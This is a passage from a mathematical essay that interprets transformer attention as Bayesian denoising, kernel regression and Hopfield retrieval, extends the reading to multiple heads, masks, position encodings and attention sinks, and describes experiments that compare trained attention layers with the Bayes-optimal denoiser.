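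It does not make the prior over context vectors uniform, and it breaks the regrouping on which Henderson and Fehr's proof relies. Dividing each key by its own length gives the score

$$\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\|q\|\,\|k_i\|\sqrt{d}}$$

The factor $1/\|k_i\|$ varies across context vectors, so no single projected query $u$ yields all the scores as dot products with the $z_i$. The Bayesian reading still works if the impulses are placed at the normalised keys. But attention then averages the values rather than the keys, so its output is the expected value vector for an unknown key, not a denoised query.

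Unit-length vectors also need a different scaling. With $d = 64$, dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ would keep all scores between $-0.125$ and $0.125$, so no weight could be more than 1.28 times another. A head that has to select among keys needs a larger multiplier. If the score is $\beta\, q \cdot k_i$ for unit vectors, the noise variance in key space is $1/\beta$, which doesn't involve $\sqrt{d}$.

### Attention as kernel regression

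The formula also has readings that involve no noisy query. The oldest comes from statistics. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson each proposed estimating an unknown function at a new point by averaging the known values at nearby points:

$$\hat{f}(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(q, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_j K(q, k_j)}$$

The kernel $K$ decreases with distance. Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and keys of equal length is softmax attention, where the keys are the data points and the values are the measurements there. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) derives this for unit-length queries and keys and shows that the kernel's bandwidth, or width, is the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the dot products. With ordinary scaling, the bandwidth is $d^{1/4}$, which is also the standard deviation of the noise in the Bayesian reading.

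Kernel regression handles the values more easily than denoising does, because keys and values can belong to different spaces and the average of the values is the estimate itself. *Test-time regression* derives this average as the constant $M$ that minimises $\sum_i K(q, k_i)\|v_i - M\|^2$. The derivation can be extended by fitting a straight line near the query instead of a constant. On a synthetic prediction task with 256 time steps, where the rate of change of the data shifted after a quarter of the sequence, the straight-line version adapted better than softmax attention. The test used no learned parameters, so it compares the formulas themselves.

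The Bayesian reading adds an interpretation of the bandwidth. In kernel regression, a wide kernel blurs the function and a narrow one uses too few data points, so the bandwidth should shrink as data accumulate. In denoising, the noise determines the bandwidth, which stays the same however many context vectors there are. Smart and colleagues prove that a denoiser with such a fixed scale still reaches the optimum as the context grows. Standard attention divides by $\sqrt{d}$ at every context length, which suits a denoiser better than a regression on growing data.

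The two readings also differ in what other kernels imply. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* considers kernels that are exactly zero beyond some distance, so that most context vectors get no weight. In regression, one can choose such a kernel freely, but in a denoiser the kernel is the probability density of the noise, so the same choice assumes that the noise never exceeds a certain size.

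### Memory, energy and gradients

Ramsauer and colleagues read attention as retrieval from an associative memory in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020). A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and has a state, which it changes step by step to lower a quantity known as the energy. In a successful retrieval the state starts near a stored pattern and settles there. With the context vectors as patterns and the projected query as the starting state $s$, a suitable energy is

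$$E(s) = \frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 - \sqrt{d}\, \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{s \cdot z_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The second term contains a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Its gradient is attention, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) observes. Differentiating the logarithm divides by the sum, which gives the softmax weights, and differentiating each exponential brings down its $z_i$:

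$$\nabla_s \left[\sqrt{d}\, \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{s \cdot z_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right] = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i = \mathrm{Attn}(s, Z)$$

The gradient of the energy at $s$ is therefore $s - \mathrm{Attn}(s, Z)$, so a gradient descent step of size 1 from $u$ gives exactly $\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z)$.

The Bayesian reading says what the energy measures. Under Henderson and Fehr's prior, let $p(u)$ be the probability density of the noisy observation, which is a mixture of Gaussians centred on the context vectors. Its logarithm is

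$$\log p(u) = -\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}} + \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{u \cdot z_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Up to a constant, $E(u)$ is thus $-\sqrt{d}\,\log p(u)$, so queries with lower energy are more probable. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) similarly matches the energy of such a memory network to the free energy of a diffusion model trained on a mixture of impulses. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in small steps.

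Taking the gradient of $\log p(u)$ and multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$ gives $\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z) - u$, so

$$\mathrm{Attn}(u, Z) = u + \sqrt{d}\, \nabla \log p(u)$$

This is Tweedie's formula, a classical result that holds for any prior under Gaussian noise. The posterior mean is the observation plus the noise variance times the gradient of the log density. In the two-vector example, the correction is $(0.245, -0.622, 0, 0)$, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest.

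The size of that correction depends on the choice of observation as well as on attention, so the amount of noise a head has removed is undefined until one makes that choice. In the model with $\lambda = 2$, the observation is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, and the correction that leads to the same output is $(0.745, -0.122, 0, 0)$.

Suppose the observation is $u$, the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sqrt{d}$, and some prior $F$ reproduces attention over the context vectors $Z$ for every possible query. By Tweedie's formula, $F$ and $F_Z$ give the same gradient of $\log p$, and hence the same density $p$, since densities integrate to one. Two different distributions cannot give the same density after the addition of the same Gaussian noise, so $F = F_Z$. The prior, odd as it is, is therefore forced once this noise model is chosen, but the attention formula does not determine the noise model.

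A stronger requirement would force the noise to be Gaussian. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* considers the requirement that, under additive noise, the posterior mean equals the observation plus a fixed matrix times the gradient of the log density for every prior. Only Gaussian noise with that matrix as its covariance satisfies it. This is a mathematical reason to prefer Gaussian noise, but the outputs of a trained head give no evidence for it.

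The Bayesian and memory readings differ most in what counts as success. According to DyNoSeD, Ramsauer and colleagues proved that their network can retrieve a stored pattern in one update with exponentially small error, and that the number of patterns it can store grows exponentially with the dimension. The output $(1.245, 0.378, 0, 0)$ fails as retrieval because it is neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$, but it has the lowest expected squared error under the assumed prior and noise. The Bayesian reading also gives a reason to stop after one update, which the memory reading lacks. In this example, repeating the update leads to about $(1.66, 0.17, 0, 0)$ from any starting query, so the information in the query is lost.

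### How strongly the output depends on the query

Differentiating attention once more shows how much the output changes when the query does. Write $m = \mathrm{Attn}(u, Z)$. The derivative of a softmax weight is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial u} = \frac{\alpha_i (z_i - m)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A context vector gains weight when the query moves in the direction in which that vector differs from the current average. Multiplying by $z_i$ and summing gives the derivative of the output. The vectors here are rows, so $(z_i - m)^\top (z_i - m)$ is a matrix:

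$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \alpha_i (z_i - m)^\top (z_i - m) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v \mid u)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

We can replace $z_i$ by $z_i - m$ in the second factor because the weighted differences $\alpha_i(z_i - m)$ add up to zero. The resulting sum is the posterior covariance, which describes how uncertain the true vector remains after the observation. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) states the same relation for keys, without the scaling, as a standard property of log-sum-exp functions, whose gradient is the weighted mean and whose matrix of second derivatives is the weighted covariance.

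In the example the two context vectors differ by $(2, -1, 0, 0)$, and the product of the weights is 0.235. In the first two coordinates, the posterior covariance and the derivative are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v \mid u) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.940 & -0.470 \\ -0.470 & 0.235 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial u} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.470 & -0.235 \\ -0.235 & 0.118 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first coordinate of the query by 0.1 should change the output by about $(0.047, -0.024)$. Recomputing attention at $(1.1, 1, 0, 0)$ gives a change of $(0.046, -0.023)$.

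The trace of the covariance is 1.175. Smart and colleagues show that the trace of the posterior covariance, averaged over observations, is the lowest expected squared error any denoiser can achieve. So in the Bayesian reading, a head's estimate is still uncertain when the head responds strongly to small changes in its query.

When one weight is close to 1, the covariance is close to zero and the output hardly responds. *Echo* (2026) shows that the absolute values in any row of the softmax's derivative matrix add up to at most $2(1 - \alpha_{\max})$, where $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest weight. For a weight of 0.99, this bound is 0.02. Training signals that reach the query through attention shrink accordingly, which Vaswani and colleagues wanted to avoid by scaling the scores. In Bayesian terms, when the posterior puts almost all its probability on one component, a slightly different observation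 barely changes it.

The posterior covariance is the same under all the models above, whereas the prior and the noise variance depend on the model chosen. Each model gives the same posterior probabilities to the same context vectors, so the posterior mean and covariance are also the same. Claims about a head's remaining uncertainty are therefore safer than claims about its prior, although they still assume that the true vector is one of the context vectors.

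### Attention as classification

Bishop's result, which inspired Henderson and Fehr, concerns classification. For Gaussian classes with centres $\mu_k$ and a shared variance $\sigma^2$, the class probabilities of a data point $x$ are a softmax over

$$\frac{\mu_k \cdot x}{\sigma^2} + \log \pi_k - \frac{\|\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the context vectors are the class centres and the query is the data point, the first term is the attention score and the other two form an offset for each class. A neural network's final classifier can learn such offsets, but an attention head has no free parameter for each context vector. Henderson and Fehr's prior, $\pi_k \propto \exp(\|\mu_k\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, comes from making the two offset terms cancel.

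With equal class probabilities, only the length terms remain. In the two-vector example, $z_1$ scores 0.5 higher than $z_2$, but the length terms reverse this and put $z_2$ ahead by 0.25. The length terms also appear in the corresponding formula that *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* gives for two classes sharing an arbitrary covariance matrix.

Other accounts apply the classification idea directly to attention. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) models the queries as a mixture of Gaussians centred on the keys and interprets an attention weight as the probability that a given key accounts for the query. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* points out that the centres in attention are keys, which the network computes afresh for each input, rather than lasting parameters as in an ordinary mixture model.

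Classification and denoising give the same weights, but classification doesn't explain why attention uses them to take an average. A classifier normally reports the most probable class or the list of probabilities, and the average of two class centres usually belongs to neither class. If the noise is in the observation, the context vector is the unknown to be estimated, and the weighted average is the estimate that minimises expected squared error.

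Chedid describes a still weaker reading, which needs no model of the query. It introduces an unknown source $J$, one of the positions in the context, and defines the probability that $J = i$ as the attention weight $\alpha_i$. If source $i$ supplies the value $z_i W^V$ on average, the head's output is the expected value supplied by the unknown source. This holds for unequal lengths, normalised keys and any other way of computing scores, and it covers the value matrix without a separate step. But the reading has very little content, because any nonnegative weights that add up to one can be called probabilities in this way. A model with a prior and a noise distribution also predicts which queries should occur and how the weights should change if the noise or the prior did. Those predictions can fail, but testing them requires choosing among the models that are consistent with the formula.

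## Extending the reading to many heads, masks and positions

Henderson and Fehr proved the identity for one query and one head of cross-attention. Transformers also run many heads at once, apply attention within a single sequence, hide later words from earlier ones and encode word order in several ways. Fehr and Henderson extended the construction to every kind of attention in an encoder-decoder transformer. They did not test decoder-only models, the design behind most large language models. Many decoder-only models encode positions by rotating queries and keys, which the original proof does not cover.

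### Several heads, several observations

Let $p$ be the number of coordinates of a context vector and $h$ the number of heads. Each head usually has keys with $p/h$ coordinates, so it divides its dot products by $\sqrt{p/h}$. (Fehr and Henderson write $d$ for the full width, which makes this $\sqrt{d/h}$.) Head $r$ has its own matrices and therefore its own projected query:

$$u_r = u' W^Q_r (W^K_r)^\top$$

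From here the single-head proof applies unchanged. All heads have the same impulses, the same prior weights and the same noise variance, $\sqrt{p/h}$. They differ in their observations and in the value matrix that transforms the estimate. BART-large, one of the models Fehr and Henderson tested, has a width of 1,024 and 16 heads, so its keys have 64 coordinates and the noise variance is 8. A single head with keys of the full width would have a noise variance of 32.

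The layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by an output matrix. If $W^O_r$ is the block of that matrix that acts on head $r$, the layer returns

$$\sum_{r=1}^{h} \mathrm{Attn}(u_r, Z)\, W^V_r W^O_r$$

Each term contains a posterior mean, but the sum is not the estimate one would get from $h$ independent observations of a single true vector. Bayes' rule combines evidence before it normalises. Chedid writes this out for observations that arrive one after another: their log-likelihoods add up, and one normalisation follows. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ for every observation, the weights would be

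$$w_i \propto \pi_i \prod_{r=1}^{h} \exp\left(-\frac{\|u_r - z_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\sum_r u_r \cdot z_i}{\sigma^2} - \frac{(h-1)\|z_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The last term corrects for the prior, which is part of every head's score but should count only once.

In the two-vector example, with $z_1 = (2,0,0,0)$, $z_2 = (0,1,0,0)$ and noise variance 2, one head has the observation $(1,1,0,0)$ and gives $z_1$ a weight of 0.622. A second head has the observation $(0,3,0,0)$ and gives $z_1$ a weight of 0.182. If both were observations of the same vector, the posterior probability of $z_1$ would be 0.148, lower than either head's weight, because both observations lie closer to $z_2$. Averaging the two weights instead gives 0.402.

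Chedid points out that the joined outputs form one joint posterior mean only under a joint model in which all heads condition on the same evidence. The simplest such model gives every head its own true vector $v_r$, drawn independently from the prior. One head's observation gives no information about another head's vector, so the posterior means don't change. Because the value and output matrices act linearly, the layer's output is the posterior mean of $\sum_r v_r W^V_r W^O_r$. But independence is a strong assumption, because all the projected queries are functions of the same input vector, and an error in that vector affects every head.

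Separate heads can also do different parts of one job. According to *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, the same matrices in a single head control both how it shrinks an observation and how it selects a component, and two heads can overcome this limitation.

### Queries that fill only part of the space

A head's keys have fewer dimensions than its context vectors, so its projected queries fill only part of the space that the assumed noise fills. In BART-large, the queries lie in a subspace of at most 64 of the 1,024 dimensions. Noise with variance 8 per coordinate has an expected squared length of at least $960 \times 8 = 7{,}680$ perpendicular to that subspace, so observations generated by this model would typically lie about 88 units or more from it.

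A small example shows how the formula still gives the right weights. Let the context vectors be $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, and let the key be the first coordinate, so $d = 1$ and the noise variance is 1. Both keys equal 1, so attention weights the two vectors equally. In the denoising formula, the projected query has the form $(a, 0)$, and its second coordinate is treated as an observed zero. That zero favours the first vector by a factor of $e^{4.5} \approx 90$. The prior favours the second vector, which is longer, by the same factor. Part of the prior's odd preference for long vectors therefore cancels evidence from coordinates outside the key.

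A different noise model avoids this. Suppose the head takes $d$ noisy measurements of the true vector $v$, instead of seeing all $p$ of its coordinates:

$$q = v W^K + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sqrt{d}\, I)$$

If the prior weights are proportional to $\exp(\|k_i\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d})$, the posterior probabilities are again the attention weights, and the posterior mean of $v$ is still $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i$, which has all $p$ coordinates. Chedid and *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* also model queries as scattered around keys, but they treat the value as the unknown, whereas here it is the context vector from which the network computed the key. In the small case, the two vectors now have equal prior weights and equal likelihoods, so no terms need to cancel.

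Attention then resembles recovering a long vector from a few noisy readings more than cleaning up a noisy copy. The prior also becomes less extreme. If the coordinates of both context vectors and keys are typically of size 1, then in BART-large a one per cent difference in squared length changes the prior odds between two context vectors by a factor of 1.9, but between two keys by a factor of only 1.04.

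The drawback is that heads with different key matrices no longer share a prior. This matters for NVIB because Fehr and Henderson compute one set of prior weights and reuse it in every head. Grouped-query attention, where several query heads share keys and values, reduces this problem because the heads in a group still have a common prior.

### Self-attention and the token's own vector

In cross-attention, the encoder fixes the prior before the decoder produces a query. In self-attention, a token's vector $z_t$ is both one of the impulses in the prior and the input from which the layer computes the observation $u_t = z_t W^Q (W^K)^\top$. The identity still holds, but the observation and the prior are no longer separate sources of information.

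Suppose $W^Q (W^K)^\top$ is the identity matrix in the two-vector example. The first token's observation is then exactly $z_1$. Attention gives $z_1$ a weight of 0.881 and returns $(1.762, 0.119, 0, 0)$. This is the right answer if the observation is a noisy copy of an unknown vector from the list, but someone who knew how the layer had produced the query would return $z_1$ unchanged.

Trained matrices need not resemble the identity, and a head can direct a token's query towards quite different vectors. Leaving each token's own vector out of its prior would separate the two sources completely, but it would also leave the first token of a decoder with nothing to attend to. Ordinary transformers do not do this.

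Fehr and Henderson separate the two roles by computing queries from the original vectors, and keys and values from the vectors that have passed through NVIB. When NVIB adds no uncertainty and its extra component has negligible weight, this reduces to ordinary self-attention. The layer solves a separate denoising problem for each token. All tokens in an encoder share one prior, but as with heads, the layer does not combine evidence from different queries.

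### Masks as conditions on the prior

A decoder generates text from left to right, and a causal mask prevents each position from using later ones. The mask adds $-\infty$ to the scores of later positions, which sets their weights to zero. Chedid accounts for this by normalising the prior over the positions that a query can access. With Henderson and Fehr's prior, the weights at position $t$ are

$$\pi_i^{(t)} = \frac{\exp\left(\|z_i\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(\|z_j\|^2 / 2\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad i \le t$$

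The prior at position $t$ is the full prior conditioned on the true vector being one of the first $t$ context vectors. With a third vector, $z_3 = (0,0,2,0)$, added to the example, the prior at position 1 puts all its weight on $z_1$. At position 2 the weights are 0.679 and 0.321, and at position 3 they are 0.404, 0.191 and 0.404. The ratio of the first two weights is the same at positions 2 and 3.

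Masking changes only the total, which cancels in the softmax, so Fehr and Henderson can apply the usual mask without recomputing the prior weights. The mask never hides the extra component that NVIB adds. At the first position, ordinary attention returns the only available context vector, whatever the query is.

A prior that changes with position is less worrying than one that changes with the content of the query. The causal mask is known before the layer computes any scores, so the prior is not adjusted to fit the observation. The same is true of padding masks and of windows that allow only the last few hundred tokens. But when a method computes all the scores and keeps only the highest, the query determines which impulses the prior contains, and no fixed prior with Gaussian noise explains the weights for all queries.

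### Position biases

The original transformer adds positional information to its input vectors before the first layer, so the context vectors already contain it and the identity needs no change.

Other models change the scores instead. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts from each score an amount proportional to the distance between the positions of the query and the context vector. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, interprets such a bias as a prior. He looks for weights that favour high scores but stay close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a given distribution over positions. The solution multiplies each exponentiated score by the prior probability of its position. A bias added to the scaled scores is therefore the logarithm of a prior weight, up to a constant. ALiBi's bias is linear in distance, so its prior falls exponentially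 with distance.

In Henderson and Fehr's construction, a bias $b_{t,i}$ joins the length term:

$$\pi_i^{(t)} \propto \exp\left(\frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}} + b_{t,i}\right)$$

Suppose the query $(1,1,0,0)$ comes from position 2 and the bias subtracts a penalty of 0.5 from the score for each step of distance. The score of $z_1$ falls from 1 to 0.5, which equals the score of $z_2$, so the two attention weights become equal. In Bayesian terms, the prior weight of $z_1$ falls from 0.679 to 0.562, which exactly balances the likelihood in favour of $z_2$. Heads with different penalties have different priors.

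Without a position bias, Litman's prior is uniform, while Henderson and Fehr's depends on vector length. They differ because Litman treats the exponentiated score as the likelihood. Its integral over all queries is infinite, so it cannot be a probability density over queries of all lengths. Converting it to a Gaussian density introduces the length term in Henderson and Fehr's prior. Both accounts include the position bias in the prior.

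A position term that depends on the query cannot go into the prior. *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* considers learned vectors for relative positions, which interact with both queries and keys. It models the query as Gaussian around the midpoint between a key and the vector for that key's relative position, with half the usual noise variance. Expanding the square in the Gaussian's exponent gives the query's dot product with the key plus its dot product with the position vector. The interaction between the key and the position vector does not involve the query, and the paper puts it into the prior.

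### Rotary embeddings

Rotary position embeddings encode positions by rotation. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls them the most common strategy for multi-head and grouped-query attention. The method splits the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with the same rotation matrices for all heads. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the score of context vector $i$ is

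$$\frac{(q R_t)(k_i R_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q R_{t-i}\, k_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

It depends on the positions only through their difference, a property that *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) uses to study how attention behaves in long contexts. Regrouping the matrices as before gives

$$u_{t,i} = u' W^Q R_{t-i} (W^K)^\top$$

The projected query now depends on $i$, so each impulse has its own observation. But Bayes' rule requires a single observation to compare with all the impulses.

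An example with two coordinates shows that no choice of $u$ can fix this. Let both context vectors be $(1,0)$, at positions 1 and 2, let $W^Q$ and $W^K$ be identity matrices, and let each position add a 90-degree rotation. A query $(1,0)$ at position 2 is rotated by 180 degrees to $(-1,0)$. The rotated keys are $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, the dot products are 0 and 1, and the attention weights are 0.330 and 0.670. In the original space the two impulses are at the same point, so every observation is equally far from both. Different prior weights for the two positions could explain this result, but the query $(-1,0)$ at the same position swaps the attention weights, and no fixed prior can explain both results.

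Working in key space solves the problem. There, the observation is the rotated query $qR_t$, the impulses are at the rotated keys $k_i R_i$, and the noise variance is $\sqrt{d}$. Rotation preserves length, so it doesn't change the prior weights. The posterior probabilities then equal the attention weights for every query, and the same prior applies at every position, apart from the mask.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) adapts its geometric theory to rotary embeddings in a similar way. It states its assumptions for vectors indexed by position, and notes that the geometry of these vectors may differ from that of the vectors passed between layers.

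The rotation could also go entirely into the keys, since only the relative angle matters. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which changes the effective positions of image tokens in multimodal models, derives this equivalence between shifting a query and shifting a stored key. The complete attention output stays the same only if the scores of all other keys, the values and the mask also stay the same. In the Bayesian reading, rotating only the keys would move all the impulses whenever the query's position changed, so rotating both is simpler.

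The difficulty is that standard rotary embeddings leave the values unrotated, so attention averages the original context vectors rather than the rotated keys. In the example, the average before $W^V$ is $(1,0)$, while the posterior mean of the rotated keys is $0.330 \times (0,1) + 0.670 \times (-1,0) = (-0.670, 0.330)$. To return a denoised query, the layer would have to average the rotated keys and then undo the rotation for the query's position, which here gives $(0.670, -0.330)$.

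In the measurement model, the unknown is a context vector $v$ together with its position $i$, and the observation is $v W^K R_i$ plus noise. Attention's actual output is the posterior mean of $v$, with the position discarded. The output is therefore still a Bayesian estimate, but it belongs to a different space from the observation.

Rotation also differs from a distance penalty in long contexts. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* proves that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no position among $t$ can have a weight above $e^{2B}/t$. For $B = 5$ and a million tokens, the limit is about 2.2 per cent. This limit applies to rotary embeddings with bounded inputs, because rotation does not change the lengths of queries and keys. ALiBi's penalty grows without bound as distance increases, so the prior can keep a fixed share of its weight on the most recent tokens however long the context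 becomes.

### Attention sinks as impulses at the origin

Trained transformers often give a large share of attention to an attention sink, a token with little relevant content, such as a separator. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, traces sinks to the requirement that attention weights add up to one. A head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and it can keep its output close to zero by putting that weight on a token whose value vector is small. In the Bayesian reading, the same requirement is the assumption that the true vector must be one of the context vectors, with no option for "none of these".

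*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on certain tasks where a layer must respond only at a trigger position, softmax attention cannot reach low loss without a strong sink. Averaged over 1,000 test examples, a trained single-layer model put almost all its attention on the first position whenever the query was not at the trigger. A model with ReLU attention reached similar accuracy without a sink, but its weights do not have to add up to one, so they are not posterior probabilities and the Bayesian reading no longer applies.

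Another solution keeps it. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts, Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j)}$$

A context vector at the origin would have the same effect. Its dot product with any projected query is zero, so its exponentiated score is 1, and it adds nothing to the weighted sum. The modified formula is therefore the posterior mean under a prior with one more impulse, $\delta_0$. The prior weights grow with vector length, so this impulse has a smaller prior weight than any nonzero context vector.

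For the query $(1,1,0,0)$ in the two-vector example, the prior weights of $z_1$, $z_2$ and the origin are 0.543, 0.257 and 0.200, and the posterior probabilities are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The output is $(1.013, 0.307, 0, 0)$, which is 0.814 times the ordinary output. The ratio of the weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ is the same as in ordinary attention. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves this in general and describes the extra term as a null route that reduces the total weight on real tokens.

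OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS replaces the 1 with $e^s$, where $s$ is a learned number. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats $s$ as a separate parameter for each head and layer, and shows that the term acts like an extra token with a zero value vector. In the Bayesian reading, learning $s$ multiplies the prior weight of the origin by $e^s$ relative to the other impulses, which can matter a great deal in long contexts. If 1,000 context vectors all have a score of zero, the origin receives a weight of only $1/1001$ when the term is fixed at 1. For the origin to receive half the weight, $s$ must be about 6.9.

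*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink is equivalent to ordinary attention multiplied by a gate:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \alpha_i \cdot \sigma\left(\log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j) - s\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

In the Bayesian reading, the gate is the posterior probability that the true vector comes from the context rather than from the extra impulse. It is 0.814 in the example. A head whose query matches nothing in the context has low scores, so its gate and output are both near zero.

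Key biases cancel in ordinary attention but not against the fixed score of a sink, so the relative weight of the impulse at the origin changes with the query. Placing the impulse at the origin of key space and giving it a value of zero restores the exact reading.

Sinks that arise in training without an added term fit the reading less well. The prior has an impulse at the sink token's context vector, which can be far from the origin, and $W^V$ removes most of that vector. The average before $W^V$ is then close to the sink token's context vector, even though the head's output is close to zero. The algebra still holds, but calling that average a denoised query would be misleading.

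### Features and verdicts

| Feature | Does the identity survive? | Cost or condition | Where the argument comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head separately | Yes | Each head has its own observation | Published: Fehr and Henderson |
| All heads together | Not as an estimate of one vector observed several times | Needs a separate, independent true vector for each head | Need for a joint model: Chedid. Independent-vector model: derived here |
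| Keys narrower than context vectors | Yes, but real queries contradict the assumed noise | Measuring in key space removes the conflict, but heads may lose their shared prior | Key-space noise: Chedid. Measurement model: derived here |
| Self-attention | Yes | A token's own vector supplies both an impulse and the observation | Construction: Fehr and Henderson. Objection: derived here |
| Causal mask | Yes | The prior is renormalised at each position | Published: Chedid; Fehr and Henderson |
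| Keeping only the highest scores | Not with a fixed prior and Gaussian noise | The prior depends on the query | Derived here |
| Additive position bias | Yes | The prior depends on position | Bias as prior: Litman. Combination with the length term: derived here |
| Rotary embeddings | Not among the context vectors; yes for the weights in key space | The output averages unrotated vectors, so it is not a denoised query | Derived here |
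| Extra 1 or learned sink score | Yes | Adds an impulse at the origin; key biases require key space | Zero-value token: *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. Impulse in the prior: derived here |

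## Testing a single trained layer against the best possible denoiser

Many combinations of prior and noise reproduce the output of attention, so a test of whether a layer really denoises has to fix both in advance. Smart and colleagues do this with a task they call in-context denoising. They choose the distribution of the true vectors and the noise, so they can calculate the Bayes-optimal denoiser and compare a trained layer with it.

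### How the test works

Each prompt uses a new distribution from some family, such as Gaussian data in a randomly chosen subspace. The experimenter draws $n$ clean context vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and one more vector $v$ from this distribution, then adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $v$ to get the corrupted vector $y$. The layer receives the context vectors and $y$, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate of $v$. Since the distribution changes with every prompt, the layer can't memorise it and has to rely on the context.

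The layer is a single attention head:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(y\, W^{KQ} z_i^\top\right) z_i\, W^{PV}$$

$W^{KQ}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W^{PV}$ acts on the average. A mask keeps $y$ out of the average, so the prior and the observation remain separate, as in cross-attention. The scores have no fixed factor of $\sqrt{d}$, and training sets their scale.

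Suppose training makes both matrices multiples of the identity, $W^{KQ} = \beta I$ and $W^{PV} = cI$. The output is then $c$ times a posterior mean with $y$ as the observation and $1/\beta$ as the noise variance. It makes sense to compare $1/\beta$ with the true noise variance because $y$ is a vector that the experimenter corrupted, unlike the projected query of an ordinary head.

### Three tasks with known answers

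All three tasks use vectors with 16 coordinates and 500 context vectors per prompt.

| Task | True vectors | Noise variance | Predicted scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces | Gaussian with variance 2 in a random 8-dimensional subspace | 1 | $c\beta = 1/3$ |
| Spheres | Uniform on an 8-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in a random 9-dimensional subspace | 0.1 | $c = 1$, $\beta = 10$ |
| Clusters | Eight clusters of variance 0.02 with centres on the unit sphere | 0.1 | $c = 1$, $\beta = 10$ |

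For subspaces, let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace and $\tau^2$ the variance of the data within it. The Bayes-optimal denoiser removes all noise outside the subspace and shrinks what is left:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid y] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, yP$$

With the values in the table, the shrinkage factor is 2/3 and the expected squared error is 5.33. The expected squared error would be 16 if the denoiser returned $y$ unchanged or always returned zero, and 8 if it projected without shrinking.

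This denoiser is linear in $y$, so it does not need a softmax. Smart and colleagues therefore also trained linear attention, which uses the dot products directly as weights and divides the sum by $n$. With scaled identity matrices, its output is $c\beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y \cdot z_i)\, z_i$. As the context grows, the average tends to $\tau^2 yP$, and the layer becomes optimal when $c\beta = 1/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2) = 1/3$.

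For spheres, the best estimate points in the direction of the projected query but is shorter than the radius, because it averages over a region of the sphere. For a typical corrupted vector in the experiment, the projection has length 1.38 and the best estimate has length 0.74, although every true vector has length 1.

Smart and colleagues' theorem for data on a sphere centred at the origin covers this task and also clusters that have shrunk to points. Its proof is short. With $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$ and $c = 1$, attention is a ratio of two averages:

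$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i \exp(y \cdot z_i / \sigma^2)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(y \cdot z_i / \sigma^2)}$$

The terms in each average are independent and bounded, so by the law of large numbers both averages converge to their expected values. Because all the vectors have the same length, dot products can replace squared distances, and the limit is the posterior mean under the true distribution.

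The error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and depends on the dimension of the space the context vectors span rather than on all 16 coordinates. But the constants in the proven bounds grow exponentially with the length of $y$ divided by $\sigma^2$. For a typical query in the sphere task with 500 context vectors, the bound on the denominator's error is dozens of times larger than the denominator. The theorem therefore guarantees little at this context length, and it assumes ideal weights, so the experiment is needed to show how well a trained layer does.

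### What the trained layers learned

Smart and colleagues trained each layer from random initial weights on 800 prompts and repeated the training with six random seeds. The layers came close to the Bayes-optimal error on all three tasks, and both matrices ended up close to multiples of the identity.

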